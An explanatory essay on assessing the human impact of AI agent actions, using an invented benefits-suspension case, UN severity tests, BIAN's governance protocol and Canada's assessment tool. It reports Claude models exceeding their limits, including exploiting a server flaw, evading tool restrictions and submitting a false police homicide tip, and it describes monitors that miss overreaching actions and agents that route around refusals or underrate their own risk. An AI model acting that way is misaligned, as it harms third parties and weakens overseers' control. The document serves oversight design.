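# Assessing human impact before an AI system acts: who is affected, how badly, and what recourse they have

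## What a human-impact assessment is and what it asks

A human-impact assessment is a written forecast of whom an AI system will affect, how badly, and what recourse those people will have. It is completed before the system goes into use or takes a particular step. Governments already use similar forecasts in fields such as transport, health and data protection. *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reduces the AI version to one question, considered alongside the system's intended use: "for whom could it fail?"

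In an invented case, a city's benefits office runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating the office's other software. The agent compares the income that claimants have declared with payroll records, and it proposes to suspend a housing benefit of €600 a month for each of 40 households that it has flagged for undeclared income. The agent is wrong in 15% of its flags, so six of these households declared everything they earned, but nobody in the office knows which six. Any household can appeal, but an appeal takes two months and the benefit stays suspended in the meantime.

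The suspensions would stop €24,000 a month in payments. Of that, €3,600 is owed to the six wrongly flagged households, each of which will have gone without €1,200 by the time its appeal succeeds. The other €20,400 is the most the city could save each month by acting on its correct flags, since some of those 34 households may still qualify for part of the benefit. The assessment should include this saving too, because an impact assessment, as the Bipartisan Policy Center uses the term, weighs benefits as well as harms, whereas a risk assessment covers only what could go wrong.

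The assessor has to find out whom the suspensions affect, how badly, and what those people can do about it. The suspensions affect more people than the 40 on the agent's list, because children live in some of those homes and landlords are waiting for the rent. Deciding how badly they are affected requires an agreed way to judge how serious a harm is.

### How bad a harm is

The most widely used notion of human impact comes from human-rights policy. In 2011 the Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the political scientist John Ruggie developed over six years of consultation. They are not legally binding. Their commentary lists three tests of severity, "scale, scope and irremediable character", which are explained in a companion guide, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012).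 Scale is the gravity of the harm. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Its opposite, remediability, is how far someone can put the harm right.

Ruggie wrote for companies, and a city has its own human-rights duties, but the three tests don't depend on who causes the harm. *Anticipate impacts*, a course page from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, applies them to AI projects generally.

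Scope is easy to assess in the benefits case, which involves 40 households, six of them wrongly flagged. Scale is harder because losing €600 a month is an annoyance to a family with savings but threatens the tenancy of a family without any, and a flag for undeclared income doesn't show whether a family has savings. Even with so few wrong flags, the harm could still count as severe, because the United Nations guide allows a harm to qualify on one test alone.

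A harm may have low remediability even if the city pays back the €1,200 when a household wins its appeal. The guide counts financial compensation only so far as it restores people to where they were, and it warns that delay can make a harm harder to repair. It gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find other jobs if they wait too long for a remedy, which makes reinstating them difficult. Similarly, a household that misses two months' rent may have borrowed at a high interest rate or lost the flat by the time the €1,200 arrives.

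So the length of an appeal affects the severity of the harm as well as the recourse people have. If the city decided appeals in five days, or kept paying until it had decided them, the same suspensions with the same error rate would do far less damage. An assessor who scores the harm before considering the appeals procedure will probably get the score wrong.

Conventional risk assessment multiplies the size of a harm by its likelihood, which can mislead assessors. Here that gives 15% of €1,200, or €180 per household, which matches no household's situation. Six households each lose €1,200 that the city owes them, and the other 34 have a different complaint or none. The United Nations guide rejects the multiplication for grave harms, on the ground that a low probability does not offset a high severity. Applied strictly, this rule gives little help to an assessor who must choose between preventing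 a common minor harm and a rare terrible one, though the guide lets probability play some role in deciding which harms an organisation tackles first.

The guide also stresses that the risks to assess are those an organisation's activities pose to people, not the lawsuits and bad press the organisation may suffer as a result. A city could write a thorough account of its own legal exposure without assessing human impact at all.

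### Actions, agents and the people on the receiving end

An AI system's action is consequential if it materially changes someone's money, rights, health, safety, access to services or standing. Suspending a benefit is consequential, but reading a payroll record or drafting a letter that nobody sends is not. The flag is a borderline case because it moves no money but may change how other departments treat the household if they can see it.

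Researchers who test AI agents have developed similar measures for single actions. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating whether agents act with an awareness of risk, rates an action by the harm it directly does, the number of entities it affects, how susceptible the target is, how much else depends on the target, whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. The framework covers both technical and practical reversibility, and the benefits case shows why both matter. Reinstating a payment takes one database entry, but getting a family back into a flat that the landlord has let to someone else is much harder. These measures don't match the human-rights tests exactly, because the framework's targets can be computer infrastructure as well as people, and an action can rate as risky without threatening anyone in particular.

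In everyday terms, an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. People use the word loosely, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study that Australia's industry department commissioned. They count a system built on a language model as an agent only if it runs in a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats.

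The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the city, not the company that built it. Much of the duty to assess falls on deployers. This is fairly reasonable because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, many of an agent's effects on equity take shape only when somebody applies it to particular people. For example, an agent that compares two sets of records does little harm when a library uses it to find overdue books, but could do more in other settings. The EU's AI Act follows this logic. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Act's Article 27 as requiring certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights before use.

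An affected party is anyone whose interests the action may affect, including people who have never used or heard of the system. The term is broader than "affected stakeholder" in the United Nations guide, which means someone whose human rights an enterprise has affected. A landlord who goes two months without rent because of the action is an affected party, even though the missing rent would hardly count as a human-rights violation.

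Recourse is the means by which an affected party can learn of an action, contest it, and have it reversed or compensated. Each part can fail separately. A household cannot contest a suspension if the letter went to an old address, and winning an appeal helps little if the payment system takes another month to resume payments. The United Nations principles likewise say that people have to know about any complaints procedure, trust it and be able to use it.

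### One assessment for the system, or one for each action

A system-level assessment covers a whole system or use. The deployer prepares it before deployment and updates it when things change. For the benefits agent, it would record the 15% error rate, the number of households the city expects to flag in a year and the two-month wait for an appeal. An action-level assessment covers one proposed action, such as the one affecting these 40 households this week, just before the agent carries it out. It could include details that a system-level assessment would not, such as that several of the flags rest on one employer's late payroll file, or that one of the families already has an eviction hearing scheduled.

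With older software, a city had less reason to choose between assessing the program and assessing each run. A program that compares two income figures and alerts a caseworker does the same thing every time, so by assessing the program the city also learns a good deal about each run. Assessing an agent reveals less about any one run, because agents choose their own steps.

According to Reid and colleagues, conventional risk management expects the organisation to list all of a system's activities before anyone approves them, but the possible activities of a broadly scoped agent are "by construction, not enumerable". Risk assessors refuse to approve what they cannot characterise, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's permitted actions until it fits the old form of assessment, which confines it to narrow, procedural work.

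For general-purpose agents, they raise two alternatives as open questions. The agent's plans could go through approval instead of the agent itself, or the organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and build up evidence of its fitness over time. They note that the second has a weakness, because nobody can penalise an AI system or hold it answerable the way they can an apprentice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same premise, that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. They argue that someone must therefore judge whether the agent's actions are appropriate while it is running. They also explain that this may go badly because people who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. For example, an official who clicks through 40 suspensions in ten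 minutes has not assessed how each one would affect the household.

How far the enumeration problem undermines a system-level assessment depends a lot on which tools the deployer gives the agent. The benefits agent may consult records in any order and reach a flag by routes that nobody foresaw, but it can hurt a household in far fewer ways. It can suspend a payment, reduce it or reclaim past payments, and the city controls which of these actions the payment system will accept from it. A deployer can list those actions in advance even if it cannot list the paths that lead to them. It could not make such a short list for an office agent with a web browser, an email account and a company card.

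Even a system that is assessed "once" may need to be reassessed. The United Nations guide holds that a single assessment is enough only where operations and their context stay largely unchanged, and it calls for new ones before major decisions and at intervals in between. The Alan Turing Institute adds triggers specific to AI, such as a change in the variables a model uses or a shift in people's behaviour that makes the training data out of date. The two approaches differ in whether reassessment happens when something changes or with every consequential action.

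A system-level assessment can also obscure severe harm to one family by averaging it with everyone else's results. An action-level assessment can miss harm that builds up across many actions, or across several systems that affect the same people. The Alan Turing Institute considers this kind of harm much harder to identify than direct harm. If the city's childcare office relies on the same faulty payroll file, one error could stop two payments to the same family, and neither office's assessment of its own action would show the combined effect.

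### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of these predecessors is the environmental assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" before they proceed. Privacy and data-protection assessments applied the method to personal data; the best known is the data protection impact assessment under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. Human-rights due diligence, as the United Nations principles describe it, added the severity tests and the aim of understanding "specific impacts on specific people".

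In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew on all of these to propose a process for public agencies. An agency would assess its own automated decision systems, disclose them to the public before acquiring them, invite comments, let outside researchers examine them, and give people a way to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. It would renew the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years. The proposal differed from the European data-protection model mainly in its public disclosure and right of challenge. Under the European model, they noted, organisations need not share their assessments with the public. They made modest claims for their method, writing that environmental statements had "by no means solved" environmental degradation, though many credited the process with making agencies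 more sensitive to it.

Governments and companies quickly adopted parts of the idea. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* records that Canada required federal agencies to use a questionnaire version, that Facebook and Google commissioned human-rights assessments of their products, and that members of the US Congress proposed a bill in 2019 to require assessments from large companies.

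### Three positions and what divides them

People who agree that the benefits agent needs a check disagree about which kind. Some want an assessment before every consequential action, so that the agent could not suspend a household's benefit without a written account of what the suspension would do to that household. Others want the city to assess the system before deployment, and again when the system changes, because that is when the city can still redesign the agent or decide against using it. A third group would drop the assessment and guarantee notice and appeal instead, which is roughly the direction Colorado took when it repealed its impact-assessment requirement.

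The disagreement comes down to five points, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

- Foresight: whether anyone can identify the affected people in advance, including those who, like the landlords, appear on no list.
- Measurement: whether two competent assessors looking at the same 40 suspensions would come to a similar view of how severe they are.
- Audit: whether an outsider can check an assessment against what the system did, or can only confirm that somebody filled in the form.
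- Compliance: whether organisations carry out the assessments that the law requires of them, and whether the results ever change a decision.
- Recourse: whether notice and appeal reach the people who need them, and soon enough to save the tenancy.

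## The case for assessing each consequential action

An agent chooses many of its steps after deployment, so people may not know whom a step will hurt until just before the agent takes it. For example, when a city assesses its benefits agent before deployment, it can't know that a particular family will be flagged or that the family will have an eviction hearing. Just before the family's payment stops, both facts are available and somebody can still prevent the harm.

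The argument is even stronger for an agent with a web browser, which can affect anyone who runs a website and anyone the website serves.

### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of such cases on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web tool.

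The clearest case for assessing each consequential action is a police tip form that an AI model filled in. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of anyone.

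Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September, ten weeks later, and the police learned of it in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never gone forward for investigation. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, though the way Anthropic had set up the test did nothing to limit the impact.

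A system-level assessment of this test would have described an agent that makes up tasks on random pages, and could hardly have listed a murder victim's family among the affected parties. Assessing the single action would have been much easier, because the message was addressed to a police force, concerned a killing and was presented as a witness's memory. If the assessment had been recorded at that moment, Anthropic could also have found the record before September.

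The case is somewhat weaker than it looks. Anthropic's instructions already contained a rough list of actions too serious for the model to take, and submitting a form wasn't on it. If the same people had listed the actions that need an assessment, they might have left forms off that list too. Someone reviewing the test in July could also have predicted that an agent free to submit forms on random pages would eventually submit one that mattered, without knowing which. Anthropic's response used both approaches. It built tooling to check actions, which blocked all the described cases when the company tried it on them, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

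Another incident illustrates how much one system's behaviour can vary between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate does not indicate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. A single assessment of the system would have covered all 43 runs without identifying those nine.

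### How BIAN's protocol works

BIAN, a banking standards body, has tried to turn action-level assessment into software. Its *Agent Governance Protocol*, now at version 0.9, specifies a server that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent has to send the server a set of documents before taking a consequential action, and the tool should run only if the server accepts them.

BIAN's *Architecture* gives the order of the steps, which would go roughly like this for the benefits agent:

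1. The agent registers a task, stating who is acting, what outcome it wants and whether the risk is low, medium, high or critical. The city names an organisation and a person who are accountable for the task, and issues a signed permission that covers only certain actions.
2. The server records the evidence and where it came from. It treats material from outside, such as an employer's payroll file, as untrusted by default.
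3. A separate agent assesses the impact of the suspensions.
4. A policy engine, which is a program that applies the city's written rules, returns one of four verdicts: allow, require approval, deny, or quarantine, which holds the task for review.
5. If the rules require approval, the task waits until a person signs it off. The city can ask for one approver, two, or several.
6. The agent submits the documents in one signed bundle. If any document is missing, out of date or withdrawn, the server refuses the action. Just before it acts, the payment system can ask the server to run the checks again.

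If the server accepts the bundle, it issues a signed receipt and adds an entry to a hash-chained log, which is designed to make later changes detectable.

Fewer actions reach the third step than the diagram implies. BIAN's *Submit impact assessment* requires the assessment only if the task is rated high or critical risk and the action is classed as "transact", "delete" or "admin". BIAN's *Introduction* says that low- and medium-risk actions go through in a single exchange with the server. Reading a payroll record would therefore need no assessment. Suspending a benefit would need one if the agent had rated the task high-risk and the city classed stopping a payment as a transaction.

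An AI agent in a role called impact assessor writes the assessment. BIAN separates this role from the agent proposing the action and from a third role that monitors compliance. BIAN's *Platform* describes a console where compliance and risk staff then read the assessments and grant approvals.

The assessment divides the future into time horizons, starting with the immediate one. For each horizon, the assessor lists the consequences, rates their severity and marks whether they are reversible. This makes sense for the benefits case, because a stopped payment that is easy to reverse this week can lead to a hard-to-reverse eviction in three months. The assessor also records which groups are affected, whether each gains or loses, and by how much. The assessor then names any harmed parties, says whether anything could reduce the harm, recommends whether to proceed, gives reasons and signs.

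For the ethics part of the assessment, the assessor states whether the action is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The assessor also applies the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" test, which involves judging an arrangement without knowing which person in it you would be. If the ethical frameworks conflict, the server escalates the task automatically. The Pareto test seems unlikely to help much in a benefits office. Every suspension makes a household worse off, including the 34 that the agent flagged correctly, so the result would be the same every week.

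Two features could weaken the assessment. BIAN's sample request leaves out the affected groups, the harmed parties and the signature, which suggests that these are optional and that an assessor could submit a valid form without naming anyone who might be hurt. The impact assessment also isn't among the documents BIAN lists for the final bundle, and the last check before execution apparently doesn't cover it. A missing assessment may still stop the action earlier, because one has to exist before the server finalises the record of the agent's decision.

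BIAN calls version 0.9 a "stable draft". Developers can already run it with the working server and code libraries BIAN provides. BIAN also provides 224 tests that check whether other servers follow the specification, but not whether an assessor's forecasts come true. BIAN suggests uses in payments, clinical care and legal work, but its documentation names no organisation that has adopted the protocol and reports no results from these settings.

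The most serious gap for the 40 households is that the assessment has no field for appeal. It doesn't record whether they will hear about the suspension, whom they can contact or how long a correction will take. It also has no fields for the alternatives the assessor considered or the number of people in an affected group. The agent gives an uncertainty score, but in the record of its own decision rather than in the assessment.

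### A fuller record

A record of who is affected, how badly, and what they can do about it needs more than BIAN's fields, but it doesn't have to be long. The table shows a completed record for the city's proposal and compares it with BIAN's format.

| Field | Entry for the proposed suspensions | In the assessment format of BIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Action and reason | Suspend housing benefit of €600 a month for 40 households because payroll records show income that they did not declare | By reference to the task and decision |
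| Affected parties | 40 tenant households, the children in some of them, and their landlords | Apparently optional; groups only, without numbers |
| Consequences over time | This week: no payment. Within two months: €1,200 less for rent, and probably debt. Later: eviction for some | Yes |
| Severity | Moderate for a household with savings, severe for one without. One family has an eviction hearing scheduled | One rating for each time horizon |
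| Reversibility | The payment: fully. Debt and arrears: partly. A lost tenancy: rarely | Yes or no for each time horizon |
| Uncertainty | 15% of flags are wrong, so six of these, and the office doesn't know which. Several rest on one employer's late payroll file. Savings unknown | No; one score in the decision record |
| Alternatives | Ask for an explanation while payments continue; hold the flags that rest on the late file; pay part of the benefit | No |
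| Notice and recourse | A letter and a phone call before any payment stops, showing the payroll entry. Appeals take two months, without payment | No |
| Recommendation | Do not suspend yet. Contact all 40 households, allow three weeks, then reassess those still in doubt | Yes |
| Responsibility | The names of the assessor and the approving official, with date and signature | Assessor's identifier and time; signature apparently optional |

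The row for alternatives makes the most difference here. If the official can choose only between suspending and not suspending, saving up to €20,400 a month looks like a good reason to suspend. Adding the option of writing to people first gives the city a chance to find the six wrong flags before anyone loses a home because of them, and the city gives up at most €20,400 for each month it waits.

A single uncertainty score can't replace the uncertainty row either. The official would learn from a score of 0.15 how often the agent is wrong, but not that the doubtful flags cluster around one payroll file, which is the information somebody could act on this afternoon.

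The 40 suspensions share most of their evidence, so one record can hold the common facts, with a line for each household whose situation differs. Without those lines, the record would omit the eviction hearing. Microsoft's *AI Agent Impact Assessment Template*, by contrast, has organisations complete one form for each agent deployment, with an owner, an assessor, a target population and a review date.

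### Which actions need a record

An organisation needs a rule for deciding which actions require a written assessment, since nobody seriously proposes writing one every time an agent opens a file. The case for assessing each consequential action depends heavily on how good that rule is.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common scheme in which software first blocks the actions that the organisation never allows, then approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether anyone could undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. In the benefits office, it might block the agent from reclaiming past payments, let it read payroll records freely, and send every suspension to an official. According to the framework, coarse categories block harmless actions, while very fine ones make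 the sorting program a burden to maintain.

Sorting by technical type is the easiest method to program, but it can fail badly. The tip to the Philadelphia police was a short text in a web form. It moved no money, deleted nothing and changed no one's access rights, so it doesn't obviously belong to any of BIAN's three classes. A server following the protocol might have let it through without an assessment. A rule based on effects, such as one covering any statement to an authority about a crime, would have required one.

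A money threshold has a similar weakness, because the same €600 matters far more to a household without savings. The city would probably do better to require a record whenever the agent stops, cuts or reclaims a payment that people live on, whatever the amount. This rule would cost more because it would send more cases to officials.

### Cost and delay

Spending 15 minutes on each of the 40 households would take an official ten hours. That is a reasonable amount of time when the suspensions are worth €24,000 a month and the city doesn't have to act the same day. The two-month appeal is a far longer delay, and at present the households bear all of it.

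Other uses leave less time to assess the impact before acting. If a bank's AI agent detects signs that a thief is using a customer's card, an hour spent on an assessment could harm the customer more than a mistaken freeze would. The bank could reasonably freeze the card first and assess the impact straight afterwards, because it can lift a freeze in seconds. That reasoning wouldn't justify closing the account before an assessment, because a closure is harder to reverse.

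When software takes hundreds of steps an hour, only another program can check them quickly enough. Anthropic runs one, called auto mode, in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company keeps the delay down. Harmless actions such as reading files skip the check. A model gives a quick yes or no on riskier actions, then reasons at length only about those it stopped. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the longer review cut this to 0.4%.

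The check was fast and convenient, but it missed some dangerous actions. Anthropic also tried it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The quick filter missed 6.6% of them, and the full process missed 17% because the second look cleared some dangerous actions along with the harmless ones. Auto mode also does much less than an impact assessment, since it gives a verdict on an action but doesn't forecast who will be harmed or give them a way to complain.

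### Approval fatigue

A record helps only if the person approving the action reads it. Most of the published evidence on whether approvers do comes from programmers whose agents ask permission before running commands, and it is discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most commands are routine, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so these rates are weak evidence that users approve prompts without careful review.

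An experiment that Anthropic describes alongside the 97% figure is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, so the exact figures may not carry over to other workplaces. The low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over a session, since they didn't change.

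Other researchers have found similar results. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. The share of code they approved rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for the agent Copilot and by 3.8 points for Devin. The study's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments favours habituation as the explanation, rather than learned trust in good work, though about a third of the reviewers whose habits had clearly changed had become stricter.

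Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

The content of prompts matters as well as their number. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common kind of prompt is a raw command on one line, which is also the least informative. More informative displays, such as a summary of the agent's plan, are much less common, but people do seem to engage with them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that gap must come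 from users who want the work done differently, but it still suggests that people will read something when it's rare and makes sense to them.

Approval fatigue is therefore a stronger argument against frequent, uninformative prompts than against assessment itself. A benefits official who gets one readable record a week, with the eviction hearing near the top, is better placed to review it carefully than a programmer facing the two-hundredth command of the day. Organisations can also do more to keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends a second look whenever one reviewer has approved many actions in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, proposes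 that prompts show whether an action can be undone and carry stronger warnings when it can't. These are mostly proposals, and there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

A clear record could also mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. An assessment written by an AI agent could mislead an official in the same way, and an official who has read 20 accurate assessments may not check the next one against the payroll file.

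Letting a program like auto mode approve actions avoids fatigue, but it mainly checks whether the user authorised an action rather than how the action would affect people. Some of its rules protect other people, for example by blocking changes to computing jobs that the agent didn't create. But the city has authorised its agent to suspend benefits, so a check on authorisation would pass all 40 suspensions, including the six wrong ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves.

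### Small actions that add up

With any threshold, small actions can escape assessment even when their combined effect exceeds it. If the city required an assessment record only for cuts above €500 a month, an agent could reduce a household's benefit by €300 twice without triggering one. This could happen unintentionally, if the agent were responding to two payroll records that arrived on different days.

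Auto mode handles a simple version of this problem by treating a chain of linked commands as one action. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the check covers what the program does, even if the command that starts it is harmless. BIAN's protocol groups actions under a task, and the permissions it issues can carry a spending limit. Neither helps much with the two cuts, because they may fall under separate tasks weeks apart, and a spending limit doesn't restrain an agent that causes harm by withholding money.

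The city could solve most of this by keeping a total for each household instead of for each action, so that a second cut of €300 triggers an assessment of the full €600. This takes little bookkeeping and works as long as the same city makes all the cuts and can match them to the same household.

Agents can also reach a forbidden result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its October report involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete the task as given. Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. The benefits office could similarly return repeated attempts to an official. If an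 official had just refused to suspend a payment, a proposal to halve it would go to the same official with the earlier refusal attached.

### An agent that calls its own action minor

BIAN's protocol is most vulnerable on this point because the agent rates the risk of its own task. BIAN's *What is AGP?* has the agent register the task with its risk level and requires an impact assessment only if that level is high or critical, so an agent can skip the assessment by entering "medium". The code sample in BIAN's *Open governance for autonomous AI agents* shows how easily this could happen. A program requesting payment of a $4,200 invoice rates its own task as medium-risk and a few lines later enters "allow" as the policy verdict. The sample is a short demonstration, and the full protocol expects a policy engine to supply the verdict. But a policy engine that relies on the agent's risk rating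 will repeat any error in that rating.

An agent can underrate an action's impact without being dishonest. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content when it wrote to the Philadelphia police, and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A model that regards a murder tip as sample text would sincerely rate it as minor. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach among the main reasons agents do dangerous things.

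One answer is to keep the agent's opinion from whoever rates the action. Auto mode's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the agent's tool results, the check was worse at catching actions that went too far. BIAN's separate assessor role is a step in the same direction, but it doesn't help if the first agent's rating determines whether the assessor is involved. The two agents may also run on the same model and share its blind spots.

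A simpler fix for the benefits agent is to attach the rating to the tool. The city can set its payment system to treat every suspension as high-risk, whatever the agent writes on the form. Someone has to decide which of the agent's tools can hurt people before it starts work, so even action-level assessment requires some work before deployment. This fix won't work for an agent that browses the web. A second model has to rate that agent's actions one at a time, and Anthropic's missed about one in six real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

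## The case for assessing the system before it is deployed

Supporters of system-level assessment think that design decisions, such as deciding which of an agent's tools can hurt people, cause or prevent most of the harm. In the benefits office, somebody decided that the agent could propose a suspension before anyone had written to the household, that payments would stop during an appeal, and that the agent could rely on payroll files that arrive late. Each choice affects every household the agent flags. Continuing payments during appeals would protect the households wrongly flagged next month as well as this month's six.

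Supporters also argue that one careful study before launch is more useful than thousands of hurried reviews afterwards. If the agent proposed 40 suspensions every week and an official spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take 520 hours a year. In that time, a lawyer, a statistician, a caseworker and a housing adviser could each spend more than three weeks studying the system before launch. They could run the agent on old cases whose outcome the office knows, find out why it is wrong 15% of the time, and ask tenants what two months without the benefit would do to them. An official can't do any of this in 15 minutes, and will probably pay less attention by the two-thousandth review.

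Before launch, the city can also still decide not to use the agent. A year later, it will have paid the supplier and moved its caseworkers to other jobs. An official who reviews a suspension has no say over whether the city should use the agent at all. In Canada's official questionnaire, departments have to state whether they considered a process without automation and what would happen if they didn't deploy the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

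The argument is much more convincing for the benefits agent, which can hurt a household in only a few ways, than for an agent with a web browser. Even in the benefits office, a study before launch couldn't find the family with the eviction hearing, though it could lead the city to add a check for such hearings.

### Who has to complete Canada's assessment

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) puts this position into practice. *Evolving AI Regulation in Canada* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2019 directive behind it as one of the first binding rules on a government's use of automated decisions. The directive covers federal bodies, not companies or cities. A general AI bill failed when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election.

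The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires one named official to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the result before a system goes into production. This official is normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system. The duty applies to any system that makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision is an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

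The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places systems that only support a decision within the directive's scope. If a Canadian federal department ran the benefits agent, it would therefore need an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) even if an official approved every suspension.

Departments complete the questionnaire twice, first at the start of the design phase, when the project team learns from the result which safeguards it will have to build. They complete it again just before production to confirm that the answers describe the system the team built, and they publish that version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guidance page for the questionnaire, recommends a team drawn from several disciplines.

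The advice about teams matters because the case for a single study depends on that study being done carefully. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) interviewed Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two of the officials who oversee the AIA. Deshaies acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality. IT departments often ran the early ones, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped for the job. Both officials thought that quality had improved where departments brought in lawyers and subject specialists, though they were commenting on a scheme they run.

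### How answers become a score

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that manage the risk. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 and 34. Many of the questions are multiple-choice. For example, the assessor rates the effects of a decision as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and then explains the choice in writing. Kaye reports that Treasury Board staff set the points for each scored answer by judging how significant the question is compared with the others.

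*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early account of the tool, says the scoring is open so that departments can see exactly where they accrue risk and where they could reduce it. The table shows the points available in each area. It also includes an invented result for the city's benefits agent, since the tool's licence lets anyone reuse the tool.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | The city's points (invented) |
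|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
| **Risk total** | **65** | **169** | **98** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 | 60 |
| **Mitigation total** | **41** | **77** | **64** |

The risk total is called the raw impact score. The tool deducts 15% from this score if the mitigation total is at least 80% of its maximum, and nothing otherwise. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

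The weights are debatable. Questions about data can add 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A system that scored the full 52 for impact and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II, or "moderate". No real system would score like that, but the example shows how adding up points can understate a grave harm. Under the United Nations guide, by contrast, a harm can count as severe on one test alone.

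The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells assessors to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is strict for mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard earns little or no credit, but lenient for risk questions, where a team that hasn't investigated a risk may score lower than one that has. Some questions about data partly avoid this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and requiring an explanation.

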